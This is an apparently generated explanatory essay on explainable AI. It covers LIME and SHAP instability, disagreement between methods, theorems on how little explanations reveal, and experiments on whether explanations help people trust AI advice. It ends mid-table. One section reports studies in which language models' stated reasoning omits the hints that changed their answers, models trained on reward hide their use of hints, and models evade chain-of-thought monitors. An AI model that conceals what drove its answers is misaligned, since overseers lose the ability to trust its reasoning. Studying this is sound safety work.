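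An explanation that changes sharply between similar inputs may not be at fault. On the earlier curve with a small ripple, $f(x) = x^2 + 0.1\sin(100(x-3))$, the height rises by about 2% between $x = 3$ and $x = 3.03$, from 9 to 9.19, while the slope changes from 16 to about −4. Both slopes are exact, so an explanation that reports them is faithful to the model, and the instability comes from the model itself. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right response depends on the purpose. A developer looking for faults may want to see the ripple, while someone trying to understand the disease that the model predicts needs an explanation that ignores it.

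Averaging over a larger neighbourhood smooths out such ripples. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast explanations can change for a variant of LIME and for SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over slightly altered inputs. Doubling the width of the neighbourhood halves the limit. However, a wide neighbourhood also made LIME miss the local features in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

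Stability is a poor substitute for accuracy when judging explanations. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three explanation methods on models simple enough for researchers to work out the correct explanations. LIME's explanations were the least stable but the most accurate.

### Settings that hide a feature

The flu example showed that LIME's weights depend on the width of the neighbourhood. For some widths, an important feature can disappear altogether.

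This happens because LIME normally divides each feature's values into four ranges when it explains a prediction from a table. For each feature, the surrogate model uses only whether a copy is in the same range as the patient, not the exact value. For a simple linear model, a blood test's weight is then the average output for copies in the patient's range minus the average for all other copies, with closer copies counting more.

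Suppose the model's average scores in the four ranges are 2, 4, 6 and 7, and the patient is in the third. If the other three ranges count equally, their average is 4.33 and the blood test gets a weight of 1.67. In a narrower neighbourhood, the top range might count for 0.6, the second for 0.2 and the lowest for 0.05. Their average is then

$$\frac{0.6 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 2}{0.85} = 6,$$

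and the blood test gets a weight of zero, although the score rises with it throughout.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect with a model that has ten inputs but uses only two of them, $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$. With a width of 1, LIME gave these two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1 and gave the other eight weights close to zero. The explanation had the right features and the right signs, but it made the first feature seem nearly three times as important as the second, although they matter equally in the model. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation and the first remained.

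The critical width of 0.53 does not apply to LIME's standard program, because Garreau and von Luxburg measured the actual distance between records, whereas the standard program counts how many features fall in a different range from the original. But the standard program is also sensitive to the width, as Gaudel et al. (2022) found in *s-LIME* when they used it to explain a prediction about wine. Increasing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features, and reducing it to 0.1 set every weight to zero. At that width, almost the only copies that count are in the same ranges as the original on every feature, so LIME has nothing to compare them with.

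There is no theory for choosing the right width, but the doctor can at least run LIME with several widths and be cautious about any feature that appears in only some of the explanations.

### Methods that disagree

People who use several explanation methods often get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Almost all thought it made no sense to compare the sizes of weights from different methods, so they compared the top features, their order and the signs of their weights. One had seen two explanations that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

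Krishna and colleagues based measures of agreement on these concerns. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that are also in the same position. If one explanation lists income, debt, age and job, in that order, and another lists debt, income, age and postcode, their feature agreement is 75% and their rank agreement is 25%. The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, across different kinds of model.

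In one study, 24 data scientists were shown pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. As the fever example showed, two methods can correctly give the same feature opposite signs. In the caffeine example, LIME and SHAP chose different features, and each did better on some measures. LIME's surrogate matched the model better on altered copies of the record, scoring 0.762 compared with 0.375, though this test used LIME's own way of making copies. SHAP's four features came closer to reproducing the model's output for the actual person and were a better guide to changing that output.

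Two methods can make the same mistake, so their agreement is not proof either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. This could be useful if it makes the models simpler near each case. But if two explanations agree because a developer trained the model that way, they are no longer independent evidence.

All of these failures can happen when everyone involved is honest, and a dishonest provider can also make a biased model yield harmless-looking explanations.

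### What an explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) set aside all practical problems and ask how much someone learns about a model from perfectly calculated explanations.

Their answer uses three sets of models:

- $\mathcal{F}$ contains every model that the doctor considers possible at the start. She might know only that the output changes smoothly, or that the model is a decision tree with no more than three tests in a row.
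- $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains the models in $\mathcal{F}$ that give her patient the same output as the real model.
- $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains the models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ that would also have the same explanation for that patient.

If $f$ is the real model, $x_0$ the patient and $E$ the explanation method, then

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\},$$

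$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}.$$

The explanation rules out the models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ but not in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, which may be only a few unusual ones. For example, a decision tree has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so learning that the slope is zero rules out only trees that split exactly at the patient's values. The remaining trees could still behave in almost any way.

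Günther and colleagues therefore compare how flexible the two sets are, using a measure from learning theory called *Rademacher complexity*. It tests how well the models in a set can match random labels:

1. Choose $n$ cases at random and toss a coin for each to give it a label of +1 or −1.
2. Find the model in the set whose outputs match these labels best. The score is the average of label times output.
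3. Repeat with new cases and new tosses, and average the scores.

In symbols,

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the label of case $x_i$ and "sup" picks out the best score in the set. Suppose that outputs range from −1 to 1. A set with only one model has a complexity of 0, because its outputs agree with the coin as often as they disagree. A set that can produce any outputs matches every label and has a complexity of 1. If every model in the set gives all cases the same output, then with two cases the best model scores 1 when the labels agree and 0 when they differ, so the complexity is 0.5.

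An explanation is *informative* if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})$ is smaller than $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$. An explanation that just repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out nothing.

#### Why a slope reveals so little

Suppose a model uses one blood test, with results from 2 to 4, and a positive output means disease. The patient's result is 3, the model's output is 0.5, and the explanation is that the slope there is 0.1. If the doctor knows that the model is a straight line, she now knows the whole model. If she knows only that it is a smooth curve, it could be either of these:

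$$A(x) = 0.5 + 0.1(x-3), \qquad B(x) = 0.5 + 0.1(x-3) - 1.4(x-3)^2.$$

| Test result | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| 3 (the patient) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The two models give this patient the same prediction with the same explanation, but they disagree about patients at either end of the range.

The proof for all smooth models uses the same idea. For any finite number of other patients with random labels, some model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ matches the labels best. With probability 1, none of these patients has a result of exactly 3, so there is a small gap around 3 with no patients in it. Inside that gap, the curve can bend until its slope at 3 is 0.1, without changing its outputs for any of these patients. The bent model is in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ and matches the labels equally well. The two sets therefore have the same complexity,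 so the slope was not informative.

The result also holds for Shapley values, which is more surprising because they depend on the model's behaviour far from the patient. The most common version depends on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the patient. A decision tree of unlimited depth can fit any sample of cases that share no feature value with the patient, using leaves small enough to exclude every case that does, and still have whatever average output the Shapley values require.

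#### Conditions that make explanations informative

The slope becomes informative if the doctor also knows that the curve can't bend sharply. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of the test result, the output at a distance $h$ from the patient is within $\beta h^2/2$ of the straight line. With $\beta = 0.1$, the output at 4 must be between 0.55 and 0.65, which rules out model B. With $\beta = 2.8$, B is possible, and the doctor can infer little from the slope about a patient at 4. The output at 3.1 must still be between about 0.50 and 0.52.

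A limit on the slope alone would not help. If the curve can never be steeper than 1, the output at 4 is at least −0.5. Learning that the slope at 3 is 0.1 hardly changes this bound, because the curve could turn downwards immediately after 3.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the other methods:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | all smooth models | models whose slope is limited and changes gradually |
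| Shapley values | trees of any depth | trees with a limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for less than 100% of matching cases | trees of any depth | trees with a limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for every matching case | – | trees of any depth |
| Some case with a different answer | smooth models, and trees of any depth | trees with a limited depth |
| The closest case with a different answer | – | smooth models, and trees of any depth |

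Limiting depth helps because a shallow tree has only a few leaves. If matching the labels of a sample takes all of them, none are left to produce the average output that the Shapley values imply.

The two explanations that are informative even for very complex models both describe a region. If an anchor always holds, every case that matches it gets the same answer, just as every case that follows the same path through a decision tree does. No case nearer to the patient than the closest counterfactual gets a different answer. Real programs rarely provide such guarantees, because they estimate an anchor's precision from samples and usually search for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest. A provider can also make a slope informative by guaranteeing a limit on how much it changes within a stated distance of the patient, provided that the model's slopes have some upper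 limit.

These conditions are weaker than Rudin's demand for a model that people can read. A neural network whose output changes gradually could satisfy them and still be a black box.

### Does this matter for a single decision?

A defender of LIME could reply that it only claims to explain one decision, not the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that every practical method examines the model's behaviour on other inputs, and that nobody can judge a method by looking at each explanation in isolation.

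This is a good reason to study what explanations reveal about the whole model, but it doesn't make an uninformative explanation useless. A counterfactual could show the loan applicant that the model would have accepted her if the clerk had typed her income correctly. For a very complex model, this explanation counts as uninformative because it gives the model's output for only one other input out of infinitely many, but that input is the one she cares about.

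The theorem also assumes that the doctor knows almost nothing about the model. If she can run it on similar patients, she can check whether its output changes gradually. The theorem applies to continuous measurements, so it doesn't cover the flu model, which uses two yes-or-no symptoms. In that model, a counterfactual reveals the output for one of only three other possible patients.

The positive results are limited because any reduction in complexity counts as informative, however small, and Günther and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how much an explanation reveals. They still find it hard to imagine that current methods could satisfy the EU's AI Act without additional guarantees. This claim goes beyond what they prove, because Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of a decision, while the theorem is about knowledge of the model.

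#### A result about the case itself

An earlier theorem is more damaging to the defence that an explanation only has to describe one decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) covers methods whose weights add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and whose weights for a sum of two models are the sum of the weights for each. Shapley values have both properties. For these methods, if the range of possible models is rich enough, any set of weights is compatible with any model behaviour close to the case being explained.

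Two models with one input show how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the applicant's value be 3:

$$f_1(x) = 2x, \qquad f_2(x) = 8x - 2x^2.$$

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 6 for the applicant, so the input gets a weight of 6 in both. If she raises her value from 3 to 4, the first model's output rises to 8 and the second's falls to 0. Someone who took the positive weight as advice to increase the value would be right about the first model but wrong about the second.

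Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, without other information, a test based only on such weights can do no better than random guessing at whether the output rises or falls near the case. The theorem doesn't apply directly to LIME, because LIME's weights don't have to add up in this way. It also doesn't make Shapley values false, because the input did contribute 6 compared with the baseline.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that explanations can misdescribe even simple models. It presents a proof that separate feature weights can't represent some very simple models in which a single group of features belongs together, and proposes giving the group one weight. In the flu model, for example, the sneeze and the headache could have one joint weight of 0.6.

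### Stated reasoning as an explanation

A language model's stated reasoning needs no separate explanation method and is easier to read than a list of weights. But the model generates it the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what determined the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning problem. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations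 that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

The other explanations often looked like ordinary reasoning. One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the hint, the model correctly reasoned that this was part of football and answered yes. With the hint, it wrote that the phrase was not common in football and answered no. A reader who saw only the second explanation could have spotted the factual mistake, but not that the hint had caused it.

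Those models are now old, and they wrote out their reasoning only when prompted. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and kept the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured an answer, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

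Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model used it, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so the omissions were not due to a lack of space.

Further training on whether answers were correct initially made Claude's reasoning more faithful, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

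These rates mean that a hint's absence from the reasoning is weak evidence that it had no effect. Suppose a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers, and the model mentions it in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. The hint is then missing from the reasoning in 950 cases, and it changed the answer in 150 of them. Finding no mention of the hint therefore lowers the probability that it changed the answer only from 20% to about 16%.

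The figures come from two models released in early 2025, and later models may mention hints more or less often. The models could also easily use the hints without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer afterwards from reasoning that a model needs to reach the answer. In its experiments, models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing when the task was too hard to solve without written steps. A long calculation may therefore be a better guide to how a model reached its answer than a paragraph defending a diagnosis, though a necessary step can still be wrong.

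A doctor can run a version of the hint experiment herself. If she wrote "I think this is flu" in her question, she can ask again in a new conversation without that sentence. The answer may vary by chance, so she should try each version several times. If "flu" is much more common when she suggests it, her suggestion influenced the answer, even if the stated reasoning doesn't mention it. But she can only test for influences she already suspects.

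## Whether explanations help people decide which predictions to trust

A doctor who judges a prediction by whether its explanation makes medical sense assumes that explanations tend to look different when the model is wrong. If the explanations always look sensible, they can't help her tell good predictions from bad ones, even if they describe the model perfectly.

### What a plausible explanation is worth

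Suppose a model is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor finds its explanation plausible in 90% of those cases, which is 720. Suppose she also finds it plausible in 80% of the 200 cases where the model is wrong, which is 160. Of the 880 plausible explanations she sees, 720 come with a correct prediction, so a plausible explanation raises the chance that the model is right from 80% to only 82%. If she found the explanation plausible in just 30% of the cases where the model is wrong, that chance would be 720 out of 780, or 92%.

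The calculation is shorter with odds. Before she reads anything, the odds that the model is right are 4 to 1. A plausible explanation multiplies them by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.9}{0.8} = 4.5, \qquad \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} = 12.$$

If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the explanation changes nothing, however convincing it is.

The table also shows what happens if the doctor follows every prediction that has a plausible explanation and overrides the rest. This again assumes that there are only two possible diagnoses. Without explanations, she would follow the model every time and get 800 right.

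| Plausible when right | Plausible when wrong | Chance of being right if plausible | Chance of being right if implausible | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 67% | 760 |
| 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% | 860 |
| 99% | 80% | 83% | 17% | 832 |

In the first row, the explanations make her worse off. Even the predictions with implausible explanations are right two times in three, so she shouldn't override them without other evidence. In the third row, the explanations can expose a few bad predictions, because an implausible explanation is a strong reason for doubt, but a plausible one still adds very little reason for trust. The dermatologist whose heatmap pointed away from the lesion may have been in this position.

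The doctor rarely knows either rate, and the second may well be high because most inputs contain something that supports a wrong answer, and LIME will list it. A patient with pneumonia may also have a headache, so a mistaken diagnosis of flu can come with a sensible list of symptoms. A hospital could estimate both rates by asking doctors to judge explanations from old cases before telling them what the patients turned out to have.

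### The average effect in experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles in which participants chose between options with a known correct answer. Haag found that people given AI advice with explanations were more accurate than people given AI advice alone, by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, this amounts to nine more correct decisions in every 1,000.

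People who had both predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.76) better than people who had no help. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions.

Even the small gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers had described how they assigned people to groups or had excluded participants afterwards. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias (−0.04 to 0.14), 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk (0.11 to 0.45). The last figure is uncertain because only four studies were in that group. Still, we would expect this pattern if weaker methods exaggerate the benefit. Without those four studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

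The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the interval for counterfactuals, −0.26 to 0.21, is too wide to conclude that they don't work. Counterfactuals are most useful when someone doubts one of the facts behind a prediction, so their advantage may not appear in experiments where participants have no reason to doubt the facts.

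An average effect close to zero can also hide two effects that cancel out. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, and explanations make people 2 percentage points more likely to accept its correct advice and 10 points more likely to accept its wrong advice. If there are only two possible answers, people gain $0.84 \times 2 = 1.7$ points of accuracy from the first change and lose $0.16 \times 10 = 1.6$ from the second. Their accuracy barely changes, but they miss more of the model's errors.

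### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found something similar. They noticed that earlier experiments had mostly used models far more accurate than the participants. In one, people could spot fake hotel reviews only 51.1% of the time, while a model was right 87.0% of the time. People who saw the model's advice with explanations reached 74.6%, but they would have done better by always agreeing with the model. Anything that makes people agree with such a model more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not it improves their judgement.

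Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Each of their 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The model classified 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the logic questions correctly. Participants learned the correct answer after each case and earned a bonus for high accuracy. For the reviews, the bonus required more than 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn it by copying the model.

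One group worked alone, and another saw the model's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the researchers usually highlighted words that LIME had picked out. For the logic questions, one of them wrote a short argument for the model's answer.

With the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the model's answer and confidence raised this to 89%, which was better than either people or the model did alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two tasks also showed no significant benefit from explanations. With beer reviews and logic questions, the explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

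The design of the explanations makes this unsurprising. The model wrongly labelled one review "positive", and the explanation highlighted the review's most positive sentence. A reader could easily stop there and miss the negative ending. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote an equally polished argument for every option, including the wrong ones. The explanations were about as plausible for wrong answers as for right ones, so by the calculation above they could hardly help.

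The model's confidence, by contrast, differed between right and wrong answers. The model misjudged one of the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident and seven of the other 25. Participants who could see the confidence already had a good clue to where the errors were, so an explanation had less to add.

Bansal and colleagues showed people an argument for the other answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly; a person who doubts the model still has to work out the right answer.

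The book reviews were an exception to the general pattern. When the model was wrong, people who saw its explanations were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the model's errors were on reviews that people found easy, so people may have recognised the mistakes and become more careful. This suggests that explanations are less harmful when users already know enough to spot the error, which is also when they need explanations least.

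*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, suggests one reason why explanations can have opposite effects. The researchers asked 200 people to classify prices with the help of an AI, and showed only some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. They then looked for cases in which someone gave up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But people who saw the AI as more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to feel more strongly that it was responsible for the result, and both of these were associated with more mistakes. Because the experiment varied only the explanations, the evidence for these separate routes is weaker than it would be if the researchers had also varied trust and the sense of responsibility.

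Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects when the AI was right and the person had started with a wrong answer. In their task, more trust made people more vulnerable to bad advice without making them noticeably better at accepting good advice.

### Missing an error in full view

These results might be due to LIME, whose explanations may not describe the model accurately. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using a linear model simple enough for people to read. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. Some saw how much the model added or subtracted for each feature, which explains a linear model's predictions exactly, while others saw only the prediction.

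The model added $350,000 for each bathroom. This worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments but badly for one the researchers invented, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. Anyone who could see the amount added per bathroom had enough information to spot the error.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw how the model worked corrected this mistake less than those who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the American average. Seeing how the model worked helped people guess what it would predict, but only when it used two features. Even then, on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, and they would have done better by simply accepting the predictions.

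This finding challenges Rudin's argument that institutions should use models people can read. One advantage of a readable model is supposed to be that its users can catch its errors, and here they caught fewer. But the participants were members of the public, and a property dealer might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately. The result also concerns only one kind of unusual case and doesn't affect Rudin's other reasons. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves found the readable model useful, because they could use the amount it assigned to bathrooms to decide which strange apartments to invent.

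They suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. To test this, they gave some of the 800 people in their fourth experiment a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't get the warning, those who could see the model's workings again stayed closer to its excessive price. Seeing the workings made no significant difference among people who got the warning, and they corrected the price more in general. The warning drew attention to the apartment and contained no information about the model. This suggests that a doctor reading a list of weights should look at the patient again before she studies the list.

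### Results with professionals

Most of this evidence comes from people without special training. Professionals might use explanations better, since they know which reasons make sense in their field. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professional sleep scorers each searched about twelve hours of recordings for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when they diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. In some phases they had the AI's suggestions from the start, and in others they used them to check arousals they had already marked.

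The AI gave either bare suggestions or "transparent" ones, which came with its confidence, the threshold it used, and charts of which signals mattered. When the scorers used the AI to check their own work, transparent suggestions improved the accuracy of their markings by about 30% over bare ones. Seven of the eight scorers said they would be willing to use the system with few or no changes.

This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations, but it depends on what counts as a correct marking. The 30% figure comes from comparing the scorers with the hospital records the researchers had used to train the AI. Anyone who accepted more of the AI's suggestions would tend to match those records more closely. The professionals agreed with each other very little, scoring about 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the hospital records partly reflect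 the habits of the people who made them.

Kraft and colleagues also compared the scorers with a consensus built from everyone's unaided markings and the hospital records. It contained 76 arousals in about six hours of sleep. These averages combine both kinds of suggestion:

| | Consensus arousals found | False arousals marked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scorer alone | 53 | 61 | 0.57 |
| Average scorer after checking with the AI | 64 | 90 | 0.57 |
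| Scorer 5 alone | 56 | 156 | 0.39 |
| Scorer 5 after checking with the AI | 75 | 236 | 0.39 |
| AI alone | 73 | 137 | 0.51 |

With the AI's help, the average scorer found 11 more arousals but also marked 29 more false ones, and the F1 score, which reflects both missed and false arousals, stayed the same. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, the scorers generally couldn't tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. The scorers added more events when suggestions came with explanations than when they didn't, which suggests that the explanations made the AI more persuasive.

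Scorer 5 is a clear case of misplaced trust, adding 19 correct events and 80 false ones, mostly by accepting the AI's suggestions. When given suggestions without explanations from the start, the same scorer looked only at the moments the AI had marked and skipped the rest of the recording, so explanations can't have caused that behavior. Professional experience alone did not protect this scorer from relying on the AI too much.

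Experience may reduce the benefit of explanations. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experienced clinicians did not benefit significantly.

A more promising result is that explanations can help experts judge their own abilities. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments in which experts made a series of predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Among those who first saw explanations of how the AI made its predictions, confidence matched performance better. They also handed over more cases and chose them more effectively. This happened only when the explanations showed that the AI reasoned differently from them, which made them less confident.

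Suppose an expert gets 90% of 60 familiar cases right and 50% of 40 unfamiliar ones, while the AI gets 80% of both right. Alone, she gets $54 + 20 = 74$ right. If explanations help her realise that she is weak on the unfamiliar cases, and she hands only those to the AI, the total is $54 + 32 = 86$. But if they make her doubt herself everywhere and she hands over all 100, the total is only 80. *Knowing (not) to know* acknowledges that explanations could also lower the confidence of people who were performing well.

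These experts compared the AI's general approach with their own and then decided which cases to keep. They did not have to judge from an explanation whether a particular prediction was right. An explanation may therefore help people divide work with an AI even if it doesn't help them much in spotting individual errors.

### Explanations that people can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the beer-review experiment, argue that an explanation helps people decide whether to trust an answer when it makes the answer easy to verify. For example, if a program says only that the left-hand exit of a maze is the correct one, someone has to solve the maze to be sure. If the program also draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall. A list of the features that made the program choose that exit would also be an explanation, but she would still have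 to solve the maze to check the answer.

By this standard, LIME's weights are a weak explanation for a doctor. She can't tell whether the patient has flu from knowing that the sneeze had a weight of 0.4. If a model instead showed her a positive virus test that she had overlooked in the patient's notes, she could read the result and believe the diagnosis because of it, without needing to trust the model very much.

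**The cost of checking.** Whether people check also depends on how much effort it takes, a factor that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues emphasised in 2023. Suppose a check always reveals an error, and an uncorrected error costs the doctor 30 minutes of extra work later. If the model is right with probability $p$, checking is worthwhile when it takes less than

$$(1 - p) \times 30 \text{ minutes}.$$

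For a model that is right 80% of the time, this limit is 6 minutes. An explanation that shortens a check from 10 minutes to 2 would give the doctor a good reason to start checking. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the limit is 36 seconds, so the same explanation wouldn't be enough. The more accurate the model, the quicker each check has to be, or a busy person will reasonably stop checking. An error that harms the patient matters far more than one that wastes the doctor's time and justifies much longer checks, but the doctor may still feel only the pressure on her time.

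The beer-review experiment offers a small hint that effort affects whether people use explanations to check an AI's answers. Hardly anyone said they had used the arguments for the logic questions this way. Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking those arguments took more effort than checking the highlighted words in a review.

A language model's written reasoning can be much easier to check than a list of feature weights, since it may contain a calculation or refer to a source. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how 23 experienced quiz players used such explanations in competitive trivia. The players teamed up with AI systems built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. On the bonus questions, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a stated confidence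 and a written explanation, and decided whether to change its answer.

In one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They said nitrogen. One AI said carbon, with 93% confidence, after using the right method but getting the arithmetic wrong. The other said nitrogen, with 87% confidence, and explained clearly that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is element 7, nitrogen. The players could verify this explanation in seconds, whereas trusting the more confident AI would have led them to the wrong answer. More generally, when the players and an AI disagreed, choosing between them by the AI's confidence worked little better than chance.

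Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited particular clues in the question. This fits the verification account, because a player can check a cited clue against the question. But the AI systems wrote their own explanations, so the researchers did not assign clues at random. People may be more willing to change their minds on questions with easily cited clues, regardless of the explanation.

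Gor and colleagues also found that coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were signs that an AI's answer was correct, but that players responded more to surface similarity and the presence of quotations. A quotation makes an answer easier to check, but it can also persuade someone who never checks it. Similarly, the richer display in the used-car experiment made people more compliant but apparently no better at spotting errors.

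People have to act on some predictions before anyone can verify them. When a bank decides on a loan, no calculation or document can establish whether the applicant will repay it. An explanation may expose a mistyped income, but if all the facts are right, the loan officer has to judge the forecast by the model's record with similar applicants.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

According to Kraft and colleagues, a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues found that people often accepted an AI's suggestions even when the suggestions were wrong, unless the interface forced them to think about the case. One such *cognitive forcing* method is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which gives them something to compare the prediction with.

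The apartment experiments offer some support. In the third, about 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before learning that there would be a model. Those who could then see its workings corrected the three-bathroom error about as well as everyone else, so showing the workings no longer did harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that pricing the apartments first may have made people notice the odd one. It may also have mattered that people had their own earlier price in front of them, whereas those in the first two experiments had their guess at the model's prediction. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to decide before or after seeing the model's prediction, so this comparison is only suggestive.

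All the sleep scorers marked the recordings themselves before checking with the AI, but this did not prevent over-reliance. Scorer 5 still added 80 false events. Deciding first also takes longer, which will matter to a doctor with many patients waiting.

Answering first can create a different problem, because people may become attached to their answer. The quiz teams always answered before they saw the AI systems' suggestions. Gor and colleagues found that teams failed to use correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and gave in to wrong ones in 1.7%. If one of the two AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed corrections rose to 64.5%. Strong teams were particularly prone to this. A doctor who has written down "flu" and then finds that one of two programs agrees with her should be careful about treating that as an independent second opinion, because the same symptoms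 may have misled both.

### Learning from outcomes

A doctor could learn how far to trust plausible explanations if she regularly found out which predictions were right, but participants in most experiments never find out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. The review had found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and that explanations didn't change this. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants the correct answers as they went along.

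Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without this feedback. A positive number in the table means the person and the AI together did better than the better of the two did alone. The intervals are 95% credible intervals.

| Participants received | Number of results | Effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
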